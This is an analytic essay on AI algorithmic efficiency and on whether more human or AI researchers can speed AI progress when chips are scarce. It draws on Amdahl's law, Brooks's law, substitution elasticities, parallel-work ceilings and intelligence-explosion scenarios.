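A developer short of chips can also look for a training method that needs less compute. The usual measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It doubles when a developer can reach the same level with half the compute. If efficiency gains compound, many small ones could make up for a shortage of chips.

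The argument for compounding is that efficiency gains multiply and free compute for finding more of them. Three independent gains of 1.2× each cut the compute for a training run by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73. The same gains usually apply to trials, so the chips on which Hugging Face can finish about 16 standard trials a day could finish about 28, and more trials should lead to more improvements. A more efficient model often takes less compute to run as well, so serving customers, writing synthetic training data and doing reinforcement learning need fewer chips, which leaves more for trials.

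Each link in this chain may pass on only part of a gain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities along a chain. If 1% more efficiency allows 1% more trials, but 1% more trials bring only 0.5% more improvement, the chain's elasticity is 0.5. Efficiency can grow faster and faster without more people or chips only if the elasticities of all the chains leading from current efficiency to new improvements add up to more than 1.

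### Cheaper text generation

Olmo 3 shows how much reinforcement learning depends on inference. Morrison and colleagues found that generating text took 87% of the energy in the 32B reasoning model's own post-training, which consisted of preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Generating the text with half the energy would have cut the energy used in these stages by 44%. The training GPUs spent most of their time waiting for generated text, so doubling the speed of generation would have nearly halved the GPU-hours used for both training and generation.

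The saving for the whole project would have been much smaller. Reinforcement learning took 17% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours, including trials, so halving it would have saved 8.5%, a gain of 1.09×. If the team had also halved the GPU-hours for pretraining, which took 49%, the total would have fallen by a third. The combined gain would have been 1.5× rather than 4×, because gains multiply only when they apply to the same work.

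Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to run a model, but by a smaller factor. Suppose a new method halves the training compute needed for a given performance, and the developer keeps the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so both shrink by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The compute to process one token for a user depends only on the number of parameters, so it also falls by a factor of 1.41.

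### Training a smaller model for longer

A developer can also use more compute in training to save some later. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes about 2, so over a model's lifetime

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and T is the number of tokens the model processes after training. A smaller model reduces the second term, but it needs more training tokens to reach the same error.

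The Chinchilla formula gives the number of extra training tokens a smaller model needs to match a larger one's loss. If both of its exponents are 0.35, which is close to published fits, limited model size and limited data add equal amounts of error at the best balance between the two. If each amount is set to 1, halving the model raises the error from size to 2^0.35, or about 1.27, so the error from data has to fall to about 0.73 to keep the sum at 2. This takes 0.73^(−1/0.35), or about 2.5, times as many tokens. With half the parameters and 2.5 times the tokens, training compute rises by a factor of about 1.25.

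The table compares Chinchilla, at its actual size and amount of training data, with two smaller models that the formula predicts would have the same error. Compute is in units of 10²³ FLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training only | After 10 trillion tokens of use | After 100 trillion tokens of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 | 20 | 146 |
| 35 billion | 3.5 trillion | 7 | 14 | 77 |
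| 17.5 billion | 23 trillion | 24 | 28 | 59 |

The model with 35 billion parameters takes less compute overall than the largest one once it has processed about 2 trillion tokens. The smallest model takes less than the middle one after about 48 trillion. By the same formula, a model less than about a seventh of the original size could never match the original's performance, because its size alone would add too much error.

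These numbers hold only if the developer has enough fresh text, which is doubtful at 23 trillion tokens. They are also in FLOP. Measured in GPU-hours, a smaller model would reach a net saving sooner, because GPU utilization is lower when generating text than when training. Patel and Han (2026) report in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that companies train frontier models for up to 100 times longer than would be Chinchilla-optimal, to save compute on reinforcement learning and serving customers.

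This practice complicates the measurement of efficiency. The 35-billion-parameter model needs 25% more training compute than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach the same error, so it looks worse when only training compute is counted, though its developer may still have made the better choice.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their errors on standard collections of text. They added the year to the Chinchilla formula, so that better methods work as if they enlarged the model and its training data by fixed percentages each year. The two effects multiply. For example, if methods doubled the effective data every 12 months and the effective model size every 24, effective compute would double every 8 months. They estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval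 of 4.5 to 14.3. That is a gain of about 2.7× a year, which people often round to 3×.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given benchmark score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× in 2025.

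| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores of small pretrained models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining error, from small experiments extended to 2023 compute | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining error of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Amodei, quoted by Byrnes | Improvements at AI companies | 4× |
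| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach a given benchmark score | 60× |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The lower ones leave out gains from post-training, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10× for early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models take much more compute to run, so some of that gain comes from shifting compute from training to inference. MIRI's number measures how quickly developers can catch up with a score that somebody has already reached, and the frontier itself may move at a different rate.

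The data are also poor. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a line through these two models alone would imply an efficiency gain of 244 million times (5¹²) a year. Statistical models avoid such results but depend on their assumptions. One Epoch AI study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, argued that this could make the study's estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. The interval around the 2024 estimate has also widened, to between 1.5× and 64× a year, after the data were updated.

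Repeating an old result is a more concrete way to measure efficiency gains. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has since matched its performance for $73 with a small open project called nanochat. That is a reduction of about 600× in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning methods 5×, faster code 2.5× and better data 8×. Excluding hardware, the gain would be 100×, or 1.9× a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year, and attribute all of it to algorithms.

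I would put more weight on these lower rates for pretraining small models, but they don't rule out faster progress at the frontier or in post-training.

### Gains that overlap

The compounding argument holds only if improvements are independent, which ablations can test. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of innovations whose separately measured efficiency gains multiply to 21.7×. Together, the innovations brought only 7.9×, at the level of performance that a transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a smaller set of changes, from an early transformer to a modern one, with separate gains that multiply to 3.5× and a combined gain of 1.3×. Presumably some of the changes fix the same problem, so making one leaves less for the others to improve.

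Patel and Han's experiment allows a similar comparison of training recipes and data. They combined seven open recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to that of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, with seven public text collections from the same years. They trained models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better recipes improved efficiency by 3.7× and better data by 12×. Those gains would multiply to 44×, but the newest recipe and the newest data together improved efficiency by only about 15×, or 1.57× a year.

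Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. In their grid of 49 combinations, adding one effect for the recipe and another for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores. This sum can fit well on average even if the newest recipe and the newest data together gain less than it predicts. The grid used a single random seed for each combination, so noise may account for part of the difference.

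On a logarithmic scale, the combined gains of 7.9× and 15× are both about 70% of the product of the individual gains. Three gains of 1.2× that overlapped to the same degree would give roughly 1.5× instead of 1.73×. Small improvements still add up, but more slowly than assumed in the argument.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues' trend implies a gain of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, though they warn that they never observed a gain that large between any two of their models. The small-scale ablations explain very little of it. Gundlach and colleagues reach only 76× even after including estimates from other studies for mixture of experts (2×), better datasets (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×).

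They attribute most of the difference to the Chinchilla correction and the switch to transformers from LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time), both of which bring larger gains at larger scales. In the first version of the paper, according to Epoch AI, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The revised version extends the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which it estimates to be about the scale of 2023, and there the switch to transformers is worth 352×. Multiplying by 3.7× for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6× for everything that doesn't depend on scale gives a total gain of about 3,400×. In logarithmic terms, 88% of this gain depends on scale.

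Measured progress can therefore continue without new ideas. A company that adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only trained larger models would have appeared to become more efficient every year, because the transformer's advantage over an LSTM trained with the same compute kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs but makes no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, over which its advantage stays at 2×.

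Forethought used the paper's first version to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved if all training had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The total gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, and efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155× comes from the switch to transformers, so the other improvements came even more slowly.

These conclusions depend on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the curves extend more than 100,000-fold beyond that, so a small error in slope would greatly change the result. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. But the paper may understate the importance of scale, because it assumes a constant 2× gain from mixture of experts. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7× at 10²²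 FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, both growing with compute.

But the record may reflect what AI companies were looking for. While compute was growing quickly, a method that suited next year's larger models was more useful to them than one that saved compute on a small model. Some methods for large models perform worse than older ones when scaled down. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements at the scale they had, and might find more than before. Forethought adds that compute might stop growing at a much higher level, where methods that nobody could have noticed before would become useful.

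I find this reply only partly convincing, because many academic groups and hobbyists can't afford large models and so already had good reasons to improve small ones. Karpathy built nanochat to be cheap to train, and if Byrnes's guess is right, better learning methods account for only 5× of its improvement over GPT-2. Epoch AI also doubts that large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, since researchers would probably have found them already. But it notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more plausible explanation than scale.

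### Data, ceilings and larger runs

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually include gains from better data. Ho and colleagues could not separate improvements in the text from improvements in how models learn from it. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge says it is misleading to call all progress that compute doesn't explain algorithmic. The distinction matters because gains from data may not carry over to larger models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs carefully selected text because it has little capacity, while a large one can use almost any text. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it.

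Distillation can make efficiency gains look larger than they are. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model BERT with 3% of its training compute. But the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first. Distillation therefore doesn't help a developer trying to be the first to reach a new level of performance.

Other gains have an upper limit. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so a run at 28%, like the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B, can improve by at most 3.6×, or about seven successive gains of 1.2×. More generally, Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that researchers can find each improvement only once. For example, they have already removed duplicated web text and corrected the balance between model size and data. Some improvements also lose their value as models grow. Ho and colleagues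 mention tokenizers and training settings that suit one scale but not the next.

Engineers may also have to regain the same efficiency repeatedly. Byrnes imagines a company whose utilization falls from 60% to 40% when it connects more chips, and whose engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company could count their work as a 1.5× gain, but also counting the additional chips at full value would count the same improvement twice, because utilization is no higher than before. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's 4× a year includes some gains of this kind, since seven years at that rate would make training about 16,000 times as efficient.

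Finally, companies rarely use efficiency gains to reduce their compute. DeepSeek trained V3 with 2.8 million GPU-hours on less powerful chips, compared with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model, according to Josephson. A company with more chips would probably use the same methods to train a larger model. Compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If efficiency triples while the final run uses four times as many FLOP, the new model gets 12 times the effective compute. Trials that have to keep pace with the largest models also grow, which can cancel the saving, so only trials that stay the same size keep the full benefit.

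## Theory: why research output grows more slowly than headcount

A company that can't get more chips may seek efficiency gains by hiring more researchers or running more AI systems that do research. There are at least five reasons to expect output to grow more slowly than headcount: communication takes time, experiments take time, people repeat one another's work, everyone shares the same chips, and an organization can keep only so many people usefully busy at once. Separately, ideas tend to get harder to find as the easy improvements run out, which slows a team of any size.

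### Communication and training

Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, argued that software managers wrongly treat people and months as interchangeable. If everyone in a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of pairs is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

A team of ten has 45 pairs of people, and a team of fifty has 1,225. If each pair talks for 15 minutes a week, each person in the team of ten spends 2.25 hours talking and has 37.75 hours of a 40-hour week left for work. Each person in the team of fifty has 27.75 hours left. The larger team therefore does 1,387.5 hours of work a week instead of 377.5, or 3.7 times as much with five times the people. On these assumptions, total work peaks at about 80 people, and each further hire reduces it.

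Newcomers also need training. Brooks gives the example of a task planned for three people over four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, so 9 person-months remain with two months left before the deadline, and the manager adds two people. If one of the original three spends a month training them, only two people do project work that month. That leaves 7 person-months for a team of five, who would finish about 4.4 months after the project began, compared with five months if the manager had added nobody. Brooks argues that dividing the work again and testing the result would use up this gain. Brooks's law, which he admits is an outrageous simplification, states that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

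A research program has no fixed deadline, so new researchers can have time to make up for the effort spent training them. Researchers also don't all have to talk to each other, so the formula describes a badly organized team better than a well organized one. If fifty people work in five groups of ten and only the group leaders coordinate across groups, the number of pairs who need to communicate falls from 1,225 to 235.

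Fast growth may still make it harder for people to work together. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories estimated that a large project can grow by up to 30% a year without straining the informal channels people rely on, according to one of Brooks's notes, reproduced in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of frontier AI companies has grown by a factor of two to three each year. When a company doubles in a year, at least half its people have been there for less than a year. At 30% growth and with no departures, the share would be 23%.

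### Waiting for results

People can also be idle because the next step depends on a result that isn't ready. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made this argument about computers. About 40% of the instructions in typical programs were data housekeeping that seemed to require a fixed order. A specialized machine might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third, so adding processors would never make a program more than five to seven times as fast. Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the argument became known as Amdahl's law, usually written as

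speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Here s is the share of the original time taken by steps that must happen in sequence, and N is the number of processors or, in this case, the factor by which the number of researchers grows. The table applies the formula to a research project in which people spend some of the time waiting for training runs.

| Share of time spent waiting | Twice the people | Ten times the people | Unlimited people |
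|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.82× | 5.3× | 10× |
| 25% | 1.60× | 3.1× | 4× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 75% | 1.14× | 1.3× | 1.33× |

If half of a project is waiting, no number of people can more than double its speed. The same limit applies when people or machines work faster. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates that doing 40% of scientific work 90 times as fast makes the whole only about 65% faster. Brooks's rule of thumb for software allots a sixth of the schedule to coding and half to testing. An AI system that wrote all the code instantly would therefore make the project only 1.2 times as fast.

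Gustafson (1988) objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that the formula assumes a problem of fixed size. Scientists at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations on 1,024 processors, with 0.4% to 0.8% of the work done sequentially. Amdahl's law predicts speedups of about 110 to 200, but they measured 1,016 to 1,021. They used the additional processors to simulate larger problems in more detail, which increased the parallel work and left the sequential part about the same.

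Researchers can do something similar by starting another project while they wait for a run to finish. Ten times as many researchers could then complete up to ten times as many projects, although no single project would finish much sooner. But those projects need ten times as many runs. If the number of chips is fixed, the company can't expand the work as Sandia did, and researchers have to queue for chips.

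### Duplicated work

Two groups that pursue the same idea without knowing of each other produce little more than one. Economists call this "stepping on toes". A standard way to represent it comes from Jones (1995), who was addressing a different problem. Earlier theories had predicted that more research would bring faster economic growth, and the records of industrialized countries didn't show this. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, research output is proportional to

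L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and A is the current level of algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ measures how much output rises when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. With λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers produce 1.41 times the output, four times as many produce twice the output, and ten times as many produce 3.2 times the output.

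The formula keeps λ constant however crowded the field becomes, which is hard to justify. Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random without consulting the others. On average, ten researchers would cover about 9.6 different ideas and twenty would cover 18.2, so doubling a small team nearly doubles its output (λ = 0.93). A hundred researchers would cover 63 ideas and two hundred would cover 87, only 1.37 times as many (λ = 0.45). Researchers who share a list of what they are trying would avoid most of this loss until they ran out of ideas.

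Historical growth rates alone can't determine λ. In the model, when effort grows steadily, efficiency grows λ ÷ β times as fast as effort. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, the record fits λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.5 equally well. But if a company suddenly doubled its researchers, its output would immediately double if λ = 1 and rise by a factor of only 1.41 if λ = 0.5.

### A fixed number of chips

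Even a perfectly coordinated team that never repeats a trial needs chips to test its ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this limit with a formula that economists use for labor and machinery:

output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is research labor, and both start at 1. The number ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is negative. In that case L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so if K stays at 1, output can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this limit is 2⁵, or 32 times the starting level.

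| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labor | Ten times | A hundred times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38× | 2.4× | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40× | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41× | 3.0× | 7.7× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 10× | None |

At ρ = −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half the time spent waiting. At ρ = 0 with fixed compute, it is the same as duplication with λ = 0.5. Doubling the labor gives nearly the same result in every row, although the ceilings range from 2 to infinity. A company that has only doubled its staff has therefore learned almost nothing about what a hundredfold increase would do.

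Economic estimates of ρ, which come from other industries, imply ceilings of about 2 to 100. Forethought doubts that they apply to AI research, partly because the underlying data typically cover only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labor to capital, whereas AI could increase research labor by many orders of magnitude. Estimates also tend to be higher when measured over longer periods, perhaps because businesses find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. If so, the shortage of chips would hardly limit progress at first but could limit it a great deal later.

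The equal weights are another guess, and they make a large difference to the ceiling, though Forethought treats them as less important than ρ. With ρ = −0.2, raising the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the ceiling from 32 to 6, while lowering the weight to 0.3 increases the ceiling to about 410.

It is also unclear what stays fixed. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more trials, which Forethought thinks weakens the limit, but skeptics reply that only near-frontier experiments count. Forethought answers that the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress didn't slow. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but not a decisive one, because the number of researchers was growing too. Some methods also need a fairly capable model before they work.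 It is hard to see how anyone could have developed today's reasoning models through trials on models the size of GPT-2.

AI systems that do research worsen the compute shortage in one way, because they also run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share rose from 0.1% to 10%, the effect on experiments would be small, but a further increase of only fivefold would take half the research compute.

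Human labor can become the scarce input instead. Tadepalli considers a company with unlimited compute in which AI can do a fraction *a* of research tasks and people must do the rest. Research capacity can be at most 1 ÷ (1 − *a*)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the people could achieve alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 4 times when AI can do half the tasks and 100 times when it can do 90%. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In their model of the whole economy, these tasks mean that automation speeds up growth only slowly, even after machines have taken over most of the work.

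### A ceiling on parallel work

The formula for duplication has no upper limit. With enough researchers, progress could be as fast as anyone liked. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell therefore proposes that

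effective effort = the smaller of raw effort and parallel capacity

Parallel capacity is the amount of effort that an organization can divide into useful tasks, carry out at the same time and combine into a result. Suppose a company can make good use of at most 1,000 researchers. Growing from 500 to 1,000 doubles its effective effort, but growing from 1,000 to 10,000 adds nothing until the company improves its tools or organization.

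This limit arises partly because some experiments depend on the results of others. Hugging Face's standard trial takes about a day and a half, so a line of research in which each trial builds on the last can complete at most about 240 trials a year. More chips allow more lines of research to run in parallel. They can also shorten a single run up to a point, but each training step still has to wait for the one before. A company can't avoid this sequence by testing every possible combination of parameter values at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion combinations, which is far too many to store or test.

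The other source is coordination. A million AI researchers would have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Trammell thinks they would do this much better than people, since new copies can start with the same weights and context and can share code and logs. Most of the training time Brooks described would disappear. Trammell therefore expects a large but limited one-time jump in capacity for parallel work.

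This matters most for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that improve AI bring ever faster progress. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallel capacity grows at least as fast as effective research inputs, the ceiling never matters and the usual models hold.
- If it grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, only more slowly.
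- If it grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell believes a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of parallel capacity, so past growth provides little evidence of where the ceiling is. A sharp cutoff is also unrealistic, because in a real organization the benefit of each additional researcher probably fades gradually as coordination gets harder.

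### How more researchers could improve the trials

Adding researchers is most worthwhile when they improve the trials a company runs, since the number of trials may be fixed. Hugging Face, for example, can finish about 16 standard trials a day on 192 chips. If one proposal in ten works, it finds about 1.6 improvements a day. If more careful thought raises the success rate to one in five, it finds about 3.2. Researchers can also get more from the same chips by designing a trial that needs half the compute or by noticing early that a run is going to fail.

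Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes the importance of selection to an extreme, arguing that when compute is scarce, there is no point in running even one AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's. That follows only if the best human already has enough good ideas to use all the available compute. Otherwise, a larger group can propose more ideas and test only the most promising.

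The benefit of a larger pool depends on how much ideas differ and how well researchers can judge them in advance. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and judgment is perfect, the best of 10 ideas is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase helps less than the one before. The gains are larger if a few ideas are far better than the rest, as one participant suggested in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Two others thought that AI systems would generate ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad. Adding more such systems would increase the number of ideas waiting to be tested without improving the ones that get tested.

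A larger staff can also include specialists whose work helps everyone else. Engineers at ByteDance raised the chip utilization of one large job to 1.58 times its initial level. The same gain on experiments would be like having 58% more chips. A small team might have nobody with the time or skill to attempt this.

New researchers may bring different ideas as well as more labor. In the example of researchers choosing among 100 ideas at random, doubling the team from 100 to 200 multiplied the number of ideas covered by 1.37. If the newcomers also thought of another 100 ideas, the larger team would cover about 127, almost exactly twice the original team's 63. Copies of one AI system currently add little of this variety because they share the same biases. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr, but he expects that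 developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

Finally, AI researchers could become better as well as more numerous. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that even very many mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. The formulas that count only the number of researchers would then underestimate what more capable systems could add.

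### A company with fewer, slower researchers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asks how much a company would lose if it had fewer, slower and less talented researchers. He imagines three companies that each have 10 million chip-years of compute.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
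| Their ability | Median at a frontier company | Similar to a fast-growing frontier company | World's best 100 |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company has one calendar year, but its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience it as 50 years with few chips. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieves. The step from the normal company to the automated one is at least as large, so he expects a speedup of at least 10 times there too, and most likely about 20. Anyone who thinks the slow company would be crippled but the automated one would gain little has to explain why more labor would stop helping at just the present amount.

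The constant-elasticity formula provides one such explanation. If we count speed as additional labor and ignore ability, the slow company has 1/250 of the normal company's labor and the automated company has 2,500 times as much. At ρ = −0.2, the slow company achieves 1/33 as much as the normal one, and the automated company achieves 12 times as much. At ρ = −0.4, the slow company achieves 1/57 as much and the automated company 5 times as much. One can therefore consistently believe that losing researchers would be disastrous and that adding them would bring much less than a tenfold gain.

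Greenblatt would object that the formula treats the present as a special point by assuming that compute and labor matter equally today. A civilization whose researchers were 50 times slower than ours could center the same formula on its own situation and conclude that researchers like ours would hardly help. There is some reason to expect a balance, since a company that gained more from spending on chips than on salaries would shift its spending toward chips. But Greenblatt notes that the compute available for AI research has grown more than 10-million-fold since 2012, which makes it unlikely that research works only within a narrow range of compute-to-labor ratios.

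That growth also gave researchers years to adapt. The slow company has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week to use them, which is less time than a large training run normally takes. A company that had always worked that way would have automated its experiments and learned to train models faster, so it would do better than the comparison suggests. The automated company would also have to adapt, though its researchers would have more time to think about how. It might also lose much of its effort to duplicated work. With λ = 0.4, a pessimistic assumption, its 50-fold larger workforce would count as only about five times as large, although duplication would not reduce the benefit of faster thinking.

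### Telling the mechanisms apart

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 1.33 if half the time goes to waiting, by 1.41 if the duplication exponent is 0.5, and by 1.40 if the limit is shared compute with ρ = −0.2. No realistic experiment could tell these results apart. A company would learn more about the cause by also doubling the chips, or by looking at how people spend their time.

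| Mechanism | Twice the people and twice the chips | What a company would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and training | Less than 2×, and lowest just after hiring | Splitting the team into independent groups raises output |
| Waiting | 1.33× to 2× for one project, depending on how well runs spread over more chips | Faster chips help even when nobody is queuing |
| Duplication | 1.41× | Logs show several people running the same trial |
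| Shared compute | 2× | Good proposals wait for chips |
| Ceiling on parallel work | No gain once the company has reached the ceiling | Better coordination tools help, but more people and chips don't |

Past growth is a poor substitute for such a test. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that labor and compute grew together, so progress that seems to come from research effort may have depended on the additional compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, or using AI labor to make the experiment cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Their answers would be guesses, but expecting little progress from more researchers alone and a lot from more of both would suggest that compute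 is the constraint.

Trammell proposes testing how much work can be done in parallel by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Each group would have the same short, fixed time, which limits how much harder the problem can become during the test. If better coordination tools let more agents join before new ones mostly repeat others' work, parallel capacity was the limit. NanoGPT's history could also help, because improvements that work equally well in any order could have come from many researchers at once. Those that work only on top of earlier ones probably had to come in sequence.

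## Statistical estimates of what more researchers add

In the constant-elasticity formula, the gain from adding researchers to a fixed number of chips depends on how easily labor can replace compute. The estimates discussed so far come from other industries. Critics of fast AI progress have used one from US manufacturing, an elasticity of 0.7, which would limit research to about six times its present speed no matter how many researchers joined. Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide, because a washing machine factory has no equivalent of running smaller experiments.

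Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a first estimate of how far researchers can replace compute, using data on AI companies' staffing, pay and compute. One of its two analyses implies that researchers can readily replace compute, and the other implies that they cannot replace it at all.

### Inferring substitution from prices

Whitfill and Wu had no direct measure of research output, so they looked at how companies responded to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can use compute in place of people will buy much more compute per person. A company that needs a fixed amount of compute for each researcher will keep the ratio the same and save the money. If every company does its research at the lowest possible cost, the constant-elasticity formula implies that

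ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage, r is the price of a unit of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and employees. Suppose r falls to a tenth of its old level while w stays the same. If σ is 0.5, compute per employee (K/H) rises 3.2-fold, and spending on compute relative to pay falls to about a third of its old level. If σ is 2, compute per employee rises a hundredfold, and spending on compute relative to pay rises tenfold. When compute gets cheaper, spending on it relative to pay falls if σ is below 1, stays the same if σ is 1, and rises if σ is above 1.

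The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations is for one company in one year, although the periods the paper lists add up to only 25. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant so that lasting differences between companies would not affect the result.

Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even faster than its relative price fell. The estimated elasticity is 2.58. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 in a simulation that allows for errors in the data. If the elasticity is above 1, a shortage of chips does not put an upper limit on the speed of research.

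### Counting experiments instead of compute

The raw-compute estimate treats a given amount of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But frontier models grew enormously in that time, and an experiment that was large enough to be informative in 2014 might say little about a model from 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore made another estimate, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

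E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

Training compute is the compute the company used to train its models that year. If research compute equals training compute, the company can run one full-size experiment. The factor x accounts for smaller experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is reliable, x is 1,000 and the company can run 1,000 of them with the same compute. As long as x doesn't change over time, its value doesn't affect the estimated elasticity.

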